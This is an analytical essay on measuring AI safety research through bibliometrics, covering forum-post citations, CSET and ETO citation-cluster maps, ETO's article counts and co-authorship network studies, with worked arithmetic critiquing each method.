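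References without a URL require a search by title, and because forum references are probably rare, even a low error rate can make a large share of the matches wrong. Suppose 150 of 50,000 references are to forum posts, and a title search finds all of them but also wrongly accepts one in every 1,000 of the rest. It will produce about 50 false matches, so about a quarter of its 200 results will be wrong. Someone has to check the results by hand, or the software has to compare authors and years as well as titles.

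A paper that cites both the LessWrong copy and the Alignment Forum copy of a post should count as citing one post. Self-citations should be counted separately, because an author who cites their own post hasn't necessarily learned anything from the forum. Some forum authors use pseudonyms, which makes self-citations harder to identify than in a journal, so any count of them is likely to be too low.

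The analyst also has to choose a denominator. In an invented example, 1,000 papers contain 50,000 references, of which 5,000 are self-citations. Forty of the papers cite forum posts, 150 times in total, and one survey paper with 250 references accounts for 70 of those citations. Forty-five of the 150 citations are to posts by one of the citing paper's own authors, and eight papers cite only such posts.

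| Invented measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers that cite any forum post | 40 ÷ 1,000 | 4.0% |
| Papers that cite a post by somebody else | 32 ÷ 1,000 | 3.2% |
| References that go to forum posts | 150 ÷ 50,000 | 0.30% |
| References that go to forum posts, leaving out all self-citations | 105 ÷ 45,000 | 0.23% |
| References that go to forum posts, leaving out the survey paper | 80 ÷ 49,750 | 0.16% |

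The largest figure is 25 times the smallest, although both describe almost the same papers. The share of papers is better for estimating how many authors use the forums at all, and the share of references is better for estimating how much of what they cite comes from there. A study should report both, along with the raw numbers, so that readers can calculate the observed-to-expected ratio.

A random sample of papers would be enough for the count. If the true share of papers citing a forum post were 4%, a sample of 400 would estimate it to within about two percentage points. Ten papers would be far too few, because even if none of them cited a post, the 95% upper limit on the true share would be 26%. Choosing ten well-known alignment papers would also favour authors who already know the forums.

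### Why authors cite blogs or avoid them

No study seems to have asked machine-learning researchers why they do or don't cite forum posts. The closest evidence comes from the academic blogs run by the London School of Economics (LSE). Arrebola (2017), in *How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere?*, found more than 800 journal articles and books in Scopus that cited posts from these blogs, then interviewed some of the authors who had cited them several times.

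Niall Cunningham, a geographer at Durham University, cited a post about a large project because its results were slow to come out in the usual way and the post was the only available source. Tim Oliver of LSE cited his own posts because he had written them as "glorified footnotes" with material that went beyond the original study. Both reasons probably apply on the alignment forums, where some posts contain results that the author never writes up and others expand on a published paper.

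Most interviewees didn't see a blog post as a substitute for a journal article. Richard Watermeyer, who studies higher education at the University of Bath, would use posts as evidence if the author explained what kind of source they were, since they lack the rigor of peer review. He trusted the LSE blogs more than most because well-regarded academics write for them. Editors also select and revise LSE posts before they appear, a check that LessWrong posts don't get. Machine-learning researchers might therefore reasonably be more reluctant to cite LessWrong than social scientists are to cite the LSE blogs.

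The LSE Impact Blog, which covers academic research and its effects, had more than 200 citations. The two LSE politics blogs had fewer, although their audiences were similar in size. Arrebola suggests that scholars in some fields are more comfortable citing blogs than scholars in others. Several interviewees read the LSE blogs only occasionally, and most said they came across posts through Twitter or word of mouth. A reference to a forum post is therefore weak evidence that the person citing it reads the forum regularly.

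This evidence has limits when applied to machine learning. More than 80% of the publications citing the LSE blogs were in the social sciences. Arrebola was employed to study the blogs' impact. He interviewed only people who had cited them repeatedly, which left out those who refuse to cite blogs.

Forum comments give some idea of why others might refuse. In the discussion about arXiv, one person said that in some areas of work it helps not to signal a connection with "a somewhat weird group" such as LessWrong users. If many authors feel this way, papers will cite fewer forum posts than their authors' reading would suggest, and the gap will be largest where reviewers are least sympathetic. A low count could then reflect the forums' reputation as well as how little researchers use them.

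### References from posts to papers

References in the other direction, from forum posts to machine-learning papers, are no better documented. The forums list the other posts and comments that link to a post, which they call "pingbacks". These lists cover only links within the forums and related sites, so they don't show which papers a post cites or which papers cite it.

Pingbacks need cleaning even as a measure of links between posts. The August 2022 post about arXiv has eleven, from seven posts and four comments. Two of the seven posts are the same weekly digest, published on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. A digest also links to posts because they appeared that week, so its link is weak evidence that anyone built on a post.

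Ordinary citation indexes would be a poor source for counting references to forum posts, even if they included every post. Google Scholar asks for formal references under a heading such as "References" or "Bibliography", so its software could easily miss links in the middle of a sentence.

An analyst would need to collect the links from the posts themselves and identify which lead to papers. Links to a paper's arXiv page, PDF, conference page and publisher's page should all count as links to the same work, and several links to that work within one post should count as one reference. Links in comments need a separate total, since other people write them. The analyst should also save a dated copy of every post, because the links can change.

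Literature round-ups would distort the result most. If an ordinary post cited five papers, and 500 of the roughly 800 links in the 2025 shallow review of technical AI safety led to papers, the review would contribute as many references as 100 ordinary posts. The reviewers linked to papers they found relevant, but may not have used them in their own research. A count should therefore report round-ups and newsletters separately, and give the share of ordinary posts that cite at least one paper as well as the total number of references.

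## Grouping papers by who cites whom: the CSET and ETO maps

Citation indexes miss most forum posts, but they record citations between papers fairly well. CSET's Map of Science uses these citations to sort papers into clusters. Papers by researchers who share the forums' concerns should form their own cluster if those researchers mainly cite one another, or be spread across clusters on subjects such as robotics and image recognition if their work has merged into mainstream machine learning. Two CSET researchers who searched the map for AI safety found eight technical clusters. They also came across a ninth, less technical cluster that contains some of the best-known writing on AI risk.

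### How the map forms clusters

Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) describe the original method in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*. They merged four large research databases and removed duplicates, which left about 238 million documents. More than half of these had no recorded references or citations, so they couldn't go into a citation network. The network started with the 54.7 million papers that had at least one reference and one citation.

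The Leiden algorithm then searched for the grouping with the highest modularity. Modularity is the share of links that fall inside clusters, minus the share that would fall inside them by chance. The textbook formula adds up one term for each cluster:

modularity = sum over clusters of [links inside the cluster ÷ all links − (link ends in the cluster ÷ all link ends)²]

In the invented example used earlier, 600 of the 10,000 references stay within the forum community, 8,910 stay within the rest of machine learning, and 490 run between the two. Each reference has two ends, so the forum community has 1,690 of the 20,000 link ends, and the rest of machine learning has 18,310. If the algorithm keeps the groups apart, 95.1% of links fall inside clusters, compared with 84.5% expected by chance, and the modularity is 0.106. If it merges them, all the links fall inside one cluster, as they would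 by chance, and the modularity is 0. The algorithm therefore keeps the groups apart, because that gives the higher modularity.

The formula uses only the total of 490 citation links between the groups and ignores their direction, so the clusters can't show which group draws on the other.

Many versions of the formula also multiply the chance term by a number called the resolution. In this example the groups stay separate at a resolution of 1, but merging them gives a higher score below about 0.32. Rahkovsky and colleagues tried 20 resolutions and chose the one that brought the average cluster closest to their target of several hundred papers. Whether two neighbouring fields appear as one cluster or two therefore depends partly on how large the researchers wanted clusters to be.

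The algorithm produced about 224,000 clusters. Rahkovsky and colleagues deleted those with fewer than 50 papers, which left 126,915. They assigned most of the remaining papers to the clusters they shared the most citation links with. The final map contained 104.9 million papers.

They also ran the method repeatedly from different random starting points, and the modularity barely changed, averaging 0.183. With so many small clusters, the share of links expected to fall inside a cluster by chance is close to zero, so if they used the standard formula, only about 18% of the links stayed inside a cluster. On average, 24% of a review article's references went to papers in its own cluster. CSET's summary, that papers in a cluster cite one another more than they cite papers in other clusters, needs qualifying because most of their references may still go outside the cluster, even though they cite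 one another far more than chance would predict.

A stable score also doesn't guarantee that the same papers end up together each time, because different groupings can have nearly the same modularity. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) now runs the map. To address this problem, its staff ran the algorithm five times and ignored any link whose two papers shared a cluster in fewer than three of the runs, according to ETO's *Documentation*.

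The map has not relied on citations alone since December 2025. ETO's *Documentation* for the current cluster dataset says that the network now combines citations with the similarity of titles and abstracts, as measured by a language model. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* says that the old clusters sometimes grouped articles on wildly different themes. The change probably makes clusters easier to interpret, but two papers can now share a cluster because they use similar words, even if neither cites the other. Bascur, Costas and Verberne (2024) point out that maps of this kind are better at forming clusters around some topics than others, and they studied how much the choice of data source affects which topics those are.

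### How the search found eight technical clusters

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) used the older map, which was based on citations alone, to look for three kinds of technical research. Robustness research tries to prevent systems from failing under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. Reward learning research tries to build systems that learn what their objective should be, usually from human behaviour or feedback, instead of having a programmer specify it.

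Toner and Acharya took their 25 search terms from a 2018 post by DeepMind's safety researchers, a list of example topics for a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy (a major funder of AI safety work), and a review of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. They left out "distributional shift", which DeepMind's post mentions, because researchers use the term in many areas of machine learning.

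They then listed every cluster in which at least 5% of papers contained one of the terms and at least half the papers were about AI. This produced 42 clusters, many of them irrelevant. For each cluster, they read the titles of 20 to 30 papers from the previous five years, including the most cited and those with the most links to the rest of the cluster. They dropped clusters on subjects such as spelling correction, visual navigation and electronic health records, which left 13.

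Finally, they read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13 clusters and kept the clusters in which at least 40% of the papers seemed relevant. Eight clusters passed, with 15,197 papers in total. The relevance estimates have a margin of error of ten percentage points.

| Area | What the cluster mostly contains | Papers | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
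| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoor attacks | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verification | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Techniques for interpreting models, especially neural networks | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from and work with people | 2,252 | 68% |
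| Reward learning | Inferring rewards from behaviour, and learning from feedback | 1,352 | 81% |
| Reward learning | Ways for people to teach robots | 435 | 62% |

The five rejected clusters had estimated relevance of 12% to 28%. One mixed interpretability papers with papers on negotiation and English classes, and Toner and Acharya couldn't identify a theme. Another covered language processing, including work on how models represent language. Toner and Acharya found it hard to say which of those papers were about interpretability, so a different reader might have kept that cluster.

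Robustness is the largest of the three areas, with 6,154 papers. Its two most cited works, "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" (2014) and "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2015), were among the first to describe adversarial examples. The robustness clusters contained almost no papers before 2014 and grew quickly from about 2017.

The interpretability clusters have 5,004 papers. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus's "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" (2014) has more than twice as many citations as any other work in them. It introduced a way to see what the inner layers of an image-recognition network respond to.

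The 4,039 reward-learning papers have older roots. Their most cited work is Brenna Argall and colleagues' 2009 survey of how robots learn from demonstrations. The next two, from 2004 and 2000, predate LessWrong and cover inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what reward would explain the behaviour it observes.

Toner and Acharya thought reward learning fit the label "AI safety" less well than the other two areas. They knew of individual researchers who worked on it because they worried about giving AI systems the wrong goals. But much of the work in these clusters seemed to have other aims, such as making robots more responsive to their users. Riedel and Deibel's rule, which selects papers by motive, would probably have excluded a large part of it.

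### The cluster on AI risk

In an appendix, Toner and Acharya describe cluster #54141, which they noticed while exploring the map. It had 1,268 papers on the future of AI, including philosophical work on AI risk and superintelligence, some technical safety research, and papers on public opinion and the philosophy of intelligence. They estimated that 41% of the papers, or about 520, were relevant to AI safety.

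Its most cited work by far was Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a popular book predicting that machines would surpass human intelligence within a few decades. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came second, followed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). Toner and Acharya suspect that many authors cite Moravec's book only for his observation that some tasks that are easy for humans are very hard for computers.

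This cluster is the closest on the map to the forums' main subject. The algorithm separated its papers from the eight technical clusters because of their citations. Toner and Acharya then left the cluster out of their main results because fewer than half of its papers counted as AI research. CSET's classifier was trained on the subject labels of arXiv papers, so it probably identified new training methods more easily than philosophical arguments about superintelligence. At 41%, the cluster would have just passed the relevance test.

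The citations suggest that general writing about AI risk and most of the technical work had different foundations. Researchers could write thousands of papers on adversarial examples that mainly cited one another, with no central role for works on AI risk. This is evidence that robustness and interpretability research, as Toner and Acharya define them, did not grow mainly out of the AI risk literature.

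The grouping is much weaker evidence that the AI risk literature had no influence on technical work, partly because the algorithm puts each paper in only one cluster. Suppose "Concrete Problems" had 1,000 citations, of which 300 came from the AI risk cluster, 250 from robustness papers, 250 from reward-learning papers, and the rest from many small clusters. The algorithm could still put it in the AI risk cluster, although 70% of its citations came from elsewhere. According to Toner and Acharya, the paper aimed to turn philosophical concerns about AI into technical problems that researchers could work on. If it succeeded, papers in other clusters would cite it.

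An idea could also start in a forum post and appear in "Concrete Problems", where a robotics researcher reads it and decides to run an experiment. If the resulting paper cited "Concrete Problems" and forty robotics papers, it would almost certainly end up in a robotics cluster, and the map would not show that its question came from a forum.

The cluster also can't serve as a proxy for the forums. Kurzweil's and Moravec's books are older than LessWrong, and well over half of the papers seemed to have little to do with AI safety. CSET's merged data came from Dimensions, Web of Science, Microsoft Academic Graph, the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, arXiv and Papers With Code. None of these is a forum, so the map can include a preprint that began as a forum post, but not the discussion that led to it.

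The current map contains better evidence than the separation between the AI risk cluster and the technical ones. ETO's *Documentation* for the map explains that, for each cluster, ETO uses citation counts to identify the clusters that cite it most and those it cites most. With the full counts, an analyst could calculate the ratio of observed to expected citations in each direction between the AI risk cluster and the technical ones. This would measure how much technical researchers cite published work on AI risk, but it would still miss references to forum posts.

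### How much depends on the search terms

Toner and Acharya acknowledge that the study depends heavily on their initial search terms. They used documents from organisations and researchers already concerned with the safety of advanced AI. Their terms included "corrigibility", an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, and "wireheading", tampering with one's own reward signal. Both words are common on the alignment forums. If such terms had determined which clusters appeared on the list, any conclusion about the spread of the forums' ideas would be partly circular.

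These two words probably made little difference. At least 22 of the 435 papers in the smallest cluster had to contain a search term, as did at least 113 of the 2,252 in the largest reward-learning cluster. The list also included "imitation learning" and "inverse reinforcement learning", ordinary robotics terms that are much more likely to have appeared in that many papers. Toner and Acharya don't report how many papers matched each term, so we can't be sure.

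A later CSET study, described in ETO's *Who cares about trust?*, used a different list of search terms. Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco took their terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework and looked for clusters in which at least 25% of articles matched. They found 18 clusters on trustworthy AI, with 29,858 articles from the previous five years alone. Privacy, explainability and robustness were prominent, and there was also considerable work on fairness and gender bias. This field was at least twice as large as the earlier one and had different concerns, but the search terms don't explain the whole difference because the threshold and the version of the map also differed.

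Toner and Acharya's estimates of relevance are inconsistent in two places. The main table lists 81% of the 1,352-paper reward-learning cluster as relevant, but the appendix lists 56%, a difference far outside the margin of error. For the smallest cluster, the table lists 62% and the appendix 59%, which is well within the margin. Toner and Acharya don't explain the discrepancy in the reward-learning cluster, but they hesitated over whether to include robots that learn by copying demonstrations, so the 56% may come from an earlier, stricter judgement.

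The discrepancy between the main table and the appendix doesn't affect which clusters were kept, because all four figures are above 40%, but it changes the estimated number of relevant papers. The main table implies about 2,900 in reward learning and 12,700 in all eight clusters, while the appendix implies about 2,550 and 12,400. The overall difference is small, but the share of reward-learning papers that are relevant falls from 72% to 63%.

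### How ETO counts individual articles

ETO also publishes the Research Almanac, which counts AI safety articles individually rather than by cluster. For these counts, ETO defines AI safety research broadly, as work focused on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with minimal harmful side effects, in real use. The definition includes robustness, explainability, alignment with human values, bias, testing, and training for people who use AI systems.

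ETO's count ordinarily excludes research agendas and theoretical arguments about which ethical principles AI should follow. It is also less likely to include articles that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for later research. Much forum writing fits these descriptions, so the count may leave it out even after it becomes a preprint. On a strict reading of these criteria, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" might not qualify either.

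ETO's *Documentation* of its article database describes how staff applied the definition. They read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each article as relevant or not. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of them and agreed with the original label 75% of the time. The team then wrote 83 simple labelling rules, most of which looked for certain words or dates, and used the resulting labels to train a classifier.

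In tests, staff judged 73.1% of the articles that the classifier labelled as AI safety to be relevant, and the classifier found 79.8% of the relevant articles. If these rates held everywhere, every 10,000 articles in ETO's count would include 2,690 irrelevant ones, and the count would miss about 1,850 relevant ones. The two errors would partly cancel, leaving the total about 9% too high. The actual error could be larger because ETO drew some of the articles that staff labelled from safety-related conferences and workshops, and a classifier tends to make more false matches for each correct one when relevant articles are rarer.

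### What has changed since the first map

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, a 2024 post, reports about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022. Annual output grew by 315% over that period, to just over four times its starting level, but safety still made up only 2% of all AI research. A companion post, ETO's *The state of global AI research*, repeats the growth and share figures and reports 54% growth in robotics for comparison.

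The following year, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312% and an especially large jump in 2023. They still made up about 2% of AI research. Other AI research was growing too, and rounding can hide a sizeable change, since 1.5% and 2.4% both round to 2%.

The newest figures cover 2019 to 2024. ETO's almanac page on AI safety lists 11,829 articles with at least one author at a US organisation (21% of the total) and 6,772 with at least one at a Chinese organisation (12%). Both figures imply a world total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10% of all English-language AI research. That implies about two million AI articles, so AI safety would be a little under 3% of AI research. This estimate is rough because it uses rounded numbers,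 but it suggests that the share may have started to rise.

The three sets of figures don't form a consistent series, as the US numbers show. In this table, the first two US totals and the last world total are calculated from ETO's percentages.

| Period | AI safety articles | US share | US articles | Chinese share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | about 12,000 | 12% |
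| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | about 13,500 | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 12% |

ETO's data must have changed between the second period and the third, which drops 2018 and adds 2024. The US count fell by about 1,700 articles. If ETO had counted both periods in the same way, that fall would mean American researchers published far fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018, but according to the almanac, US output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024.

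ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that in 2025 ETO introduced a new system for identifying authors' organisations and countries, which lowered some counts, and stopped using Web of Science, which removed about 7% of its publications. ETO found that this loss was fairly even across regions and fields, so the new system is the more likely reason for the fall in US articles. Comparisons within one set of figures are safer, and the newest set shows much faster growth in China (365%) and India (1,481%) than in the United States.

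Counts limited to leading conferences show a much clearer rise in the share of safety research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the classification of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers described earlier, finds the share grew more than 25-fold from 2019 to 2026. Silva's ten conferences also show a steep rise. ETO's figures cover far more applied research, including the medical articles, so safety can become a prominent subject at the main conferences while remaining a small part of AI research overall.

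### Which topics and papers stand out

The prominent, fast-growing clusters that ETO listed in 2024 covered data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias, and the detection of inputs unlike a system's training data. Toner and Acharya's clusters already included data poisoning and interpretability. Fairness and gender bias were new mainly because Toner and Acharya hadn't looked for them. Each of these subjects has many researchers with no connection to the alignment forums.

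The map's AI safety filter is also much looser than Toner and Acharya's selection. It accepts a cluster if ETO's classifier labels at least 10% of its articles from the past five years as AI safety. Toner and Acharya required at least 40% of a sample to be relevant.

AI safety articles averaged 33 citations in the 2024 post and 28 in the 2025 post, compared with 16 for AI research as a whole in both. A small share of heavily cited papers accounts for much of this difference. In the newest figures, ETO counts 1,643 US safety articles among the most cited, meaning the top 10% for their year of publication. These average 235.3 citations, compared with 48.1 for all US safety articles, so about 14% of US safety articles received 68% of the citations.

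Like Riedel and Deibel's citation totals, these averages don't show who cited the papers, so they can't show whether safety research has become part of mainstream machine learning.

### Why CSET's 0.8% and ETO's 2% differ

Toner and Acharya compared their 15,197 papers with more than 1.9 million papers in nearly 2,000 AI-related clusters, which gives a share of 0.8%. ETO's later figure of 2% measures something different, so it isn't evidence that the share more than doubled.

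Toner and Acharya counted every paper in eight clusters on three technical subjects. They included some irrelevant papers this way, and they expected plenty of relevant ones to be in clusters they hadn't selected. ETO counted individual articles wherever they appeared and included subjects such as bias. Its figures began in 2017, whereas some of the papers in Toner and Acharya's clusters date from 2000 or earlier.

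The denominators also differ. The 1.9 million papers came from clusters where more than half the papers were about AI, so the total included many that weren't. It also left out AI papers in other clusters, such as a study of tumour images in a cluster that was mostly about cancer. ETO counts individual articles that its classifier labels as AI.

Correcting Toner and Acharya's figure for irrelevant papers lowers it to about 0.7%, and adding the whole of cluster #54141 to the original total raises it to about 0.9%. Both results are still well below 2%. Most of the gap probably comes from ETO's broader definition and from relevant papers scattered across other clusters.

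### Why clusters from different maps can't be compared

CSET rebuilt its map in August 2021, so the clusters that Toner and Acharya described no longer existed when their study came out. For each old cluster, they added the number of the most similar new one, such as #44272 for #54141. Cluster numbers are arbitrary labels, and the new ones are probably out of date too. The version of the map that CSET (2023) released had just over 85,000 clusters, and ETO calculated its current set of about 91,000 from scratch in 2025.

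Even an accurate match can misrepresent growth. Suppose an old cluster contains 1,000 papers on robustness. The new map puts 600 of them in a cluster with 900 papers on software testing and the other 400 elsewhere. The closest match now has 1,500 papers, so robustness appears to have grown by 50%, although nobody has published anything new. With the move to text similarity, papers can also change clusters because of their wording.

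Comparisons over time are also difficult within a single version. ETO regularly adds new papers to existing clusters but doesn't create new clusters until the next full update, so papers on a new subject have to go into the existing cluster they are most strongly linked to. ETO warns against using the map to study how a field's ideas or participants have changed.

An analyst could avoid much of this by following a fixed list of papers instead of a cluster. ETO released its current clusters as an open dataset in July 2026, and its *Documentation* for a separate dataset describes AI safety labels that anyone can combine with OpenAlex. An analyst could look up which clusters now contain "Concrete Problems" and *Superintelligence*, and whether those clusters also include any papers on adversarial examples or reward learning. Nobody seems to have repeated Toner and Acharya's search on the new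 map. An even simpler way to find out whether technical researchers now cite work on AI risk more than they did in 2020 would be to choose the two sets of papers by fixed rules and count the citations between them for each year, without using clusters.

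## Who writes with whom: co-authorship networks in AI safety

A co-authorship network connects people who have written a paper together, whereas CSET's map groups papers by their citations. Such a network could show forum authors working with other machine-learning researchers even if their papers never cite a forum post. Two studies have built co-authorship networks for AI safety. One found that safety researchers mostly write with each other and seldom with AI ethics researchers. The other found a well-connected field in which people move between universities and companies. Neither study recorded which authors write on the forums.

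### Building and weighting the network

Each researcher is a point in the network, and every pair of authors on a paper gets a link. A paper with n authors creates n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 10 for a team of five and 5,050 for a team of 101. Unless the analyst gives links from large teams less weight, one company report with 101 authors counts as much as 505 five-person papers.

The physicist Mark Newman proposed giving each co-authorship link a weight of 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of authors on the paper. An author's links from one paper then add up to 1, regardless of team size. Some analysts use 1/√(n − 1) instead, which leaves large teams with more influence.

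| Weight of each link | Total for 5 authors | Total for 101 authors | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (no adjustment) | 10 | 5,050 | 505 |
| 1/√(n − 1) | 5 | 505 | 101 |
| 1/(n − 1) | 2.5 | 50.5 | 20.2 |

Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group. Betweenness centrality measures how often a person lies on the shortest paths between other people:

betweenness of a person = sum over all pairs of other people of (shortest paths through that person ÷ all shortest paths between the pair)

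Suppose Ann and Bo have written a paper with Cy, and Cy has written another with Di and Ed. The four people other than Cy form six pairs. For four of these pairs, the shortest path runs through Cy, so Cy has a betweenness of 4. The others have a betweenness of 0, as does anyone with only one paper, because all their co-authors are linked to each other.

Both measures need to be compared with a null model. One null model keeps the network fixed and shuffles the group labels among the authors, which shows how much homophily would arise if groups had no bearing on who works together. Another rewires the links at random while keeping each author's number of links the same, which shows how much of a result comes from some authors having many more co-authors than others.

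### How separate are safety and ethics authors?

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They narrowed these to 11,831 by searching for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to cut these to 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They excluded preprints, partly because many would have duplicated conference papers. Their author network includes only the 4,564 people (22%) with more than one paper in the collection.

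Homophily in this network, the share of links that joined two authors from the same group, was 83.1%. Among the links that touched a safety author, 73.5% joined two safety authors, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the groups lowers both groups' figures but counts only once in the total. For every 100 links between the groups, there must be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, stay within a group.

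By the same arithmetic, safety authors have about 55% of the link ends and ethics authors have 45%. If co-authors were paired at random, about 51% of links would be within a group (0.55² + 0.45²), compared with the actual 83.1%. Links between the groups make up 17% of the total, about a third of the 49% expected from random pairing.

Under Roytburg and Miller's own definitions, the 83.1% can't be collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", as they describe it. They call an author "pure safety" if the author's papers match only safety keywords, "pure ethics" if they match only ethics keywords, and "mixed" otherwise. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because it would have to match only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. A network of only pure authors would therefore have a homophily of 100%.

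Mixed authors, who have published work with keywords from both the safety and ethics lists, make up 51% of the network, so the results depend heavily on how the calculation treated them. The published percentages fit a simple division into two groups to within 0.1 percentage points, both in the full network and after leading authors are removed. The most likely explanation is that the calculation assigned each mixed author to the side that most of their keywords came from. If so, about half the people it counted as safety or ethics authors were mixed authors.

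Some of the mixing may come from the keyword lists themselves. "AI transparency" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics keyword, so a paper that uses the longer phrase could easily match both.

The method also inflates measured homophily, because it labels authors using the same papers that link them. Suppose every author writes three papers, a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and each author gets the label of the majority of their papers. Two authors who share one paper will have the same label 62.5% of the time, and two who share two papers will match 75% of the time. Both figures are well above the 50% that random labels would give, even though nobody in this example prefers to work with their own side.

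Roytburg and Miller's label-shuffling test doesn't correct for this, because it assigns labels without regard to the papers. A stricter test would shuffle the labels among papers, keep the author lists fixed, and recalculate each author's label. The observed 83.1% might well still exceed the result, but by less than the gap between 83% and 51%.

They also built a network that links two papers if they share an author. Homophily there was lower, at 71.2%. Of the links involving a safety paper, only 46.5% joined two safety papers, and the rest led to an ethics paper. Roytburg and Miller attribute the difference to a few authors who work on both sides. Prolific authors have a very large influence on such a network, because an author with two papers creates one link, while an author with 20 creates 190.

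### How much depends on a few authors

Roytburg and Miller then examined the shortest paths between safety authors and ethics authors. In the abstract, they attribute more than 85% of the connections between the two communities to 5% of papers, but the figures in their results are for authors.

| Share of safety–ethics paths through leading authors | Observed | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
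| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 50 authors | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| Top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The top 5% of authors, about 228 people, are on 88.1% of the paths between safety and ethics researchers. If the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random, the figure would still be 86.4%, so the division between the fields explains almost none of the concentration. Most of it arises because a few people have a great many co-authors. Dividing the same researchers in an arbitrary way, such as by the first letter of their surnames, would probably produce similar "bridges".

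Roytburg and Miller also call the connections extremely fragile, because the share of paths through the top 1% falls to zero when they remove 100 leading authors. The share also falls to zero in both null models. The top 1% is about 46 people, so if the list stayed fixed during the removals, removing 100 well-connected authors could easily have removed all of them. For the top 5%, the observed share falls more slowly than it does in the rewired networks, the opposite of what they claim in the text.

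Removing the best-connected authors has a clearer effect on homophily. It rises from 83.1% to 85.8% without the top 100, 89.7% without the top 200, and 90.7% without the top 400, so the share of links between the fields falls from 16.9% to 9.3%. These authors seem to account for a disproportionate share of the collaboration between fields, even if the path figures don't show it.

The distance between the fields is modest. Of all safety–ethics author pairs, 16.9% are connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when field labels are assigned at random. Among pairs of safety authors the share is 23.6%, but among pairs of ethics authors it is only 15.0%, so a typical ethics author is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety author than of another ethics author. Within seven steps, the difference between the cross-field share (33.8%) and the average within-field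 share (34.8%) is no longer statistically significant.

### Universities, companies and people who move between them

Social science PhD students at Columbia University posted the other study on LessWrong in 2026 and asked readers to check the data before the students went further. They collected 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand, aiming to represent what people in the field regard as its canon. They began with landmark papers, followed leads on X, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Google Scholar, and then checked the list against four reading lists, including LessWrong's selection of its best posts on AI safety. The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

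More than 95% of the authors belong to one connected component, meaning that a chain of co-authors joins any two of them. The students took this as a sign of a densely connected community, but it's weak evidence because very few links can connect a network. If one person appears on two papers with 50 authors each, all 99 people are in the same component. The students also chose papers by well-known researchers, who are more likely to have worked together, and they didn't report a null model.

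Fewer than 10% of authors listed different affiliations on different papers, but they made up over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. Most had moved between sectors in mid-career, rather than leaving graduate school for a company after their first few papers. The students concluded that a small group of such people holds the network together.

These percentages can both be correct if far fewer than a quarter of the 1,815 authors were above the 75th percentile, which would happen if most authors had only one paper and were tied at a betweenness of zero. If a full quarter were above it, 60% of them would be 272 authors, which is more than the roughly 181 who make up a tenth of the total.

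This also suggests a simpler explanation for part of the finding. An author needs at least two papers both to have a betweenness above zero and to list different affiliations on different papers. Movers would therefore be overrepresented among central authors even if moving had no effect on centrality. A fairer test would compare movers with people who had published the same number of papers but had not moved.

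The students weighted links between authors by 1/√(n − 1) and called this Newman's weighting. His original formula reduces the influence of large teams much more, as the table above shows. The choice could matter here, because 200 papers with 1,815 authors must include some large teams.

For links between institutions, the students used ln(1 + a × b), where a and b are the numbers of authors from each. A paper with five authors from each of two institutions adds ln(26), or 3.26. A paper with nine from one and one from the other adds ln(10), or 2.30. Balanced teams therefore count for more, which fits the students' view that a collaboration is stronger when more people on each side take part. The logarithm reduces the ratio between the two papers from 2.8 to 1.4.

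Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers of any institutions in the collection, but elite universities dominated the top of the ranking for eigenvector centrality, a measure that gives an institution a high score if its partners also have high scores. The students concluded that the companies were more insular. They also reported an assortativity of 0.087 for the institutional network. This measure is 1 if every link joins members of the same group and 0 if links are no more common within groups than chance would produce:

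assortativity = (observed homophily − expected homophily) ÷ (1 − expected homophily)

On this scale, the author network in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* scores about 0.66. The students don't say which groups they used for their figure, but they were probably types of institution, such as universities and companies. If so, institutions showed hardly any preference for partners of their own type.

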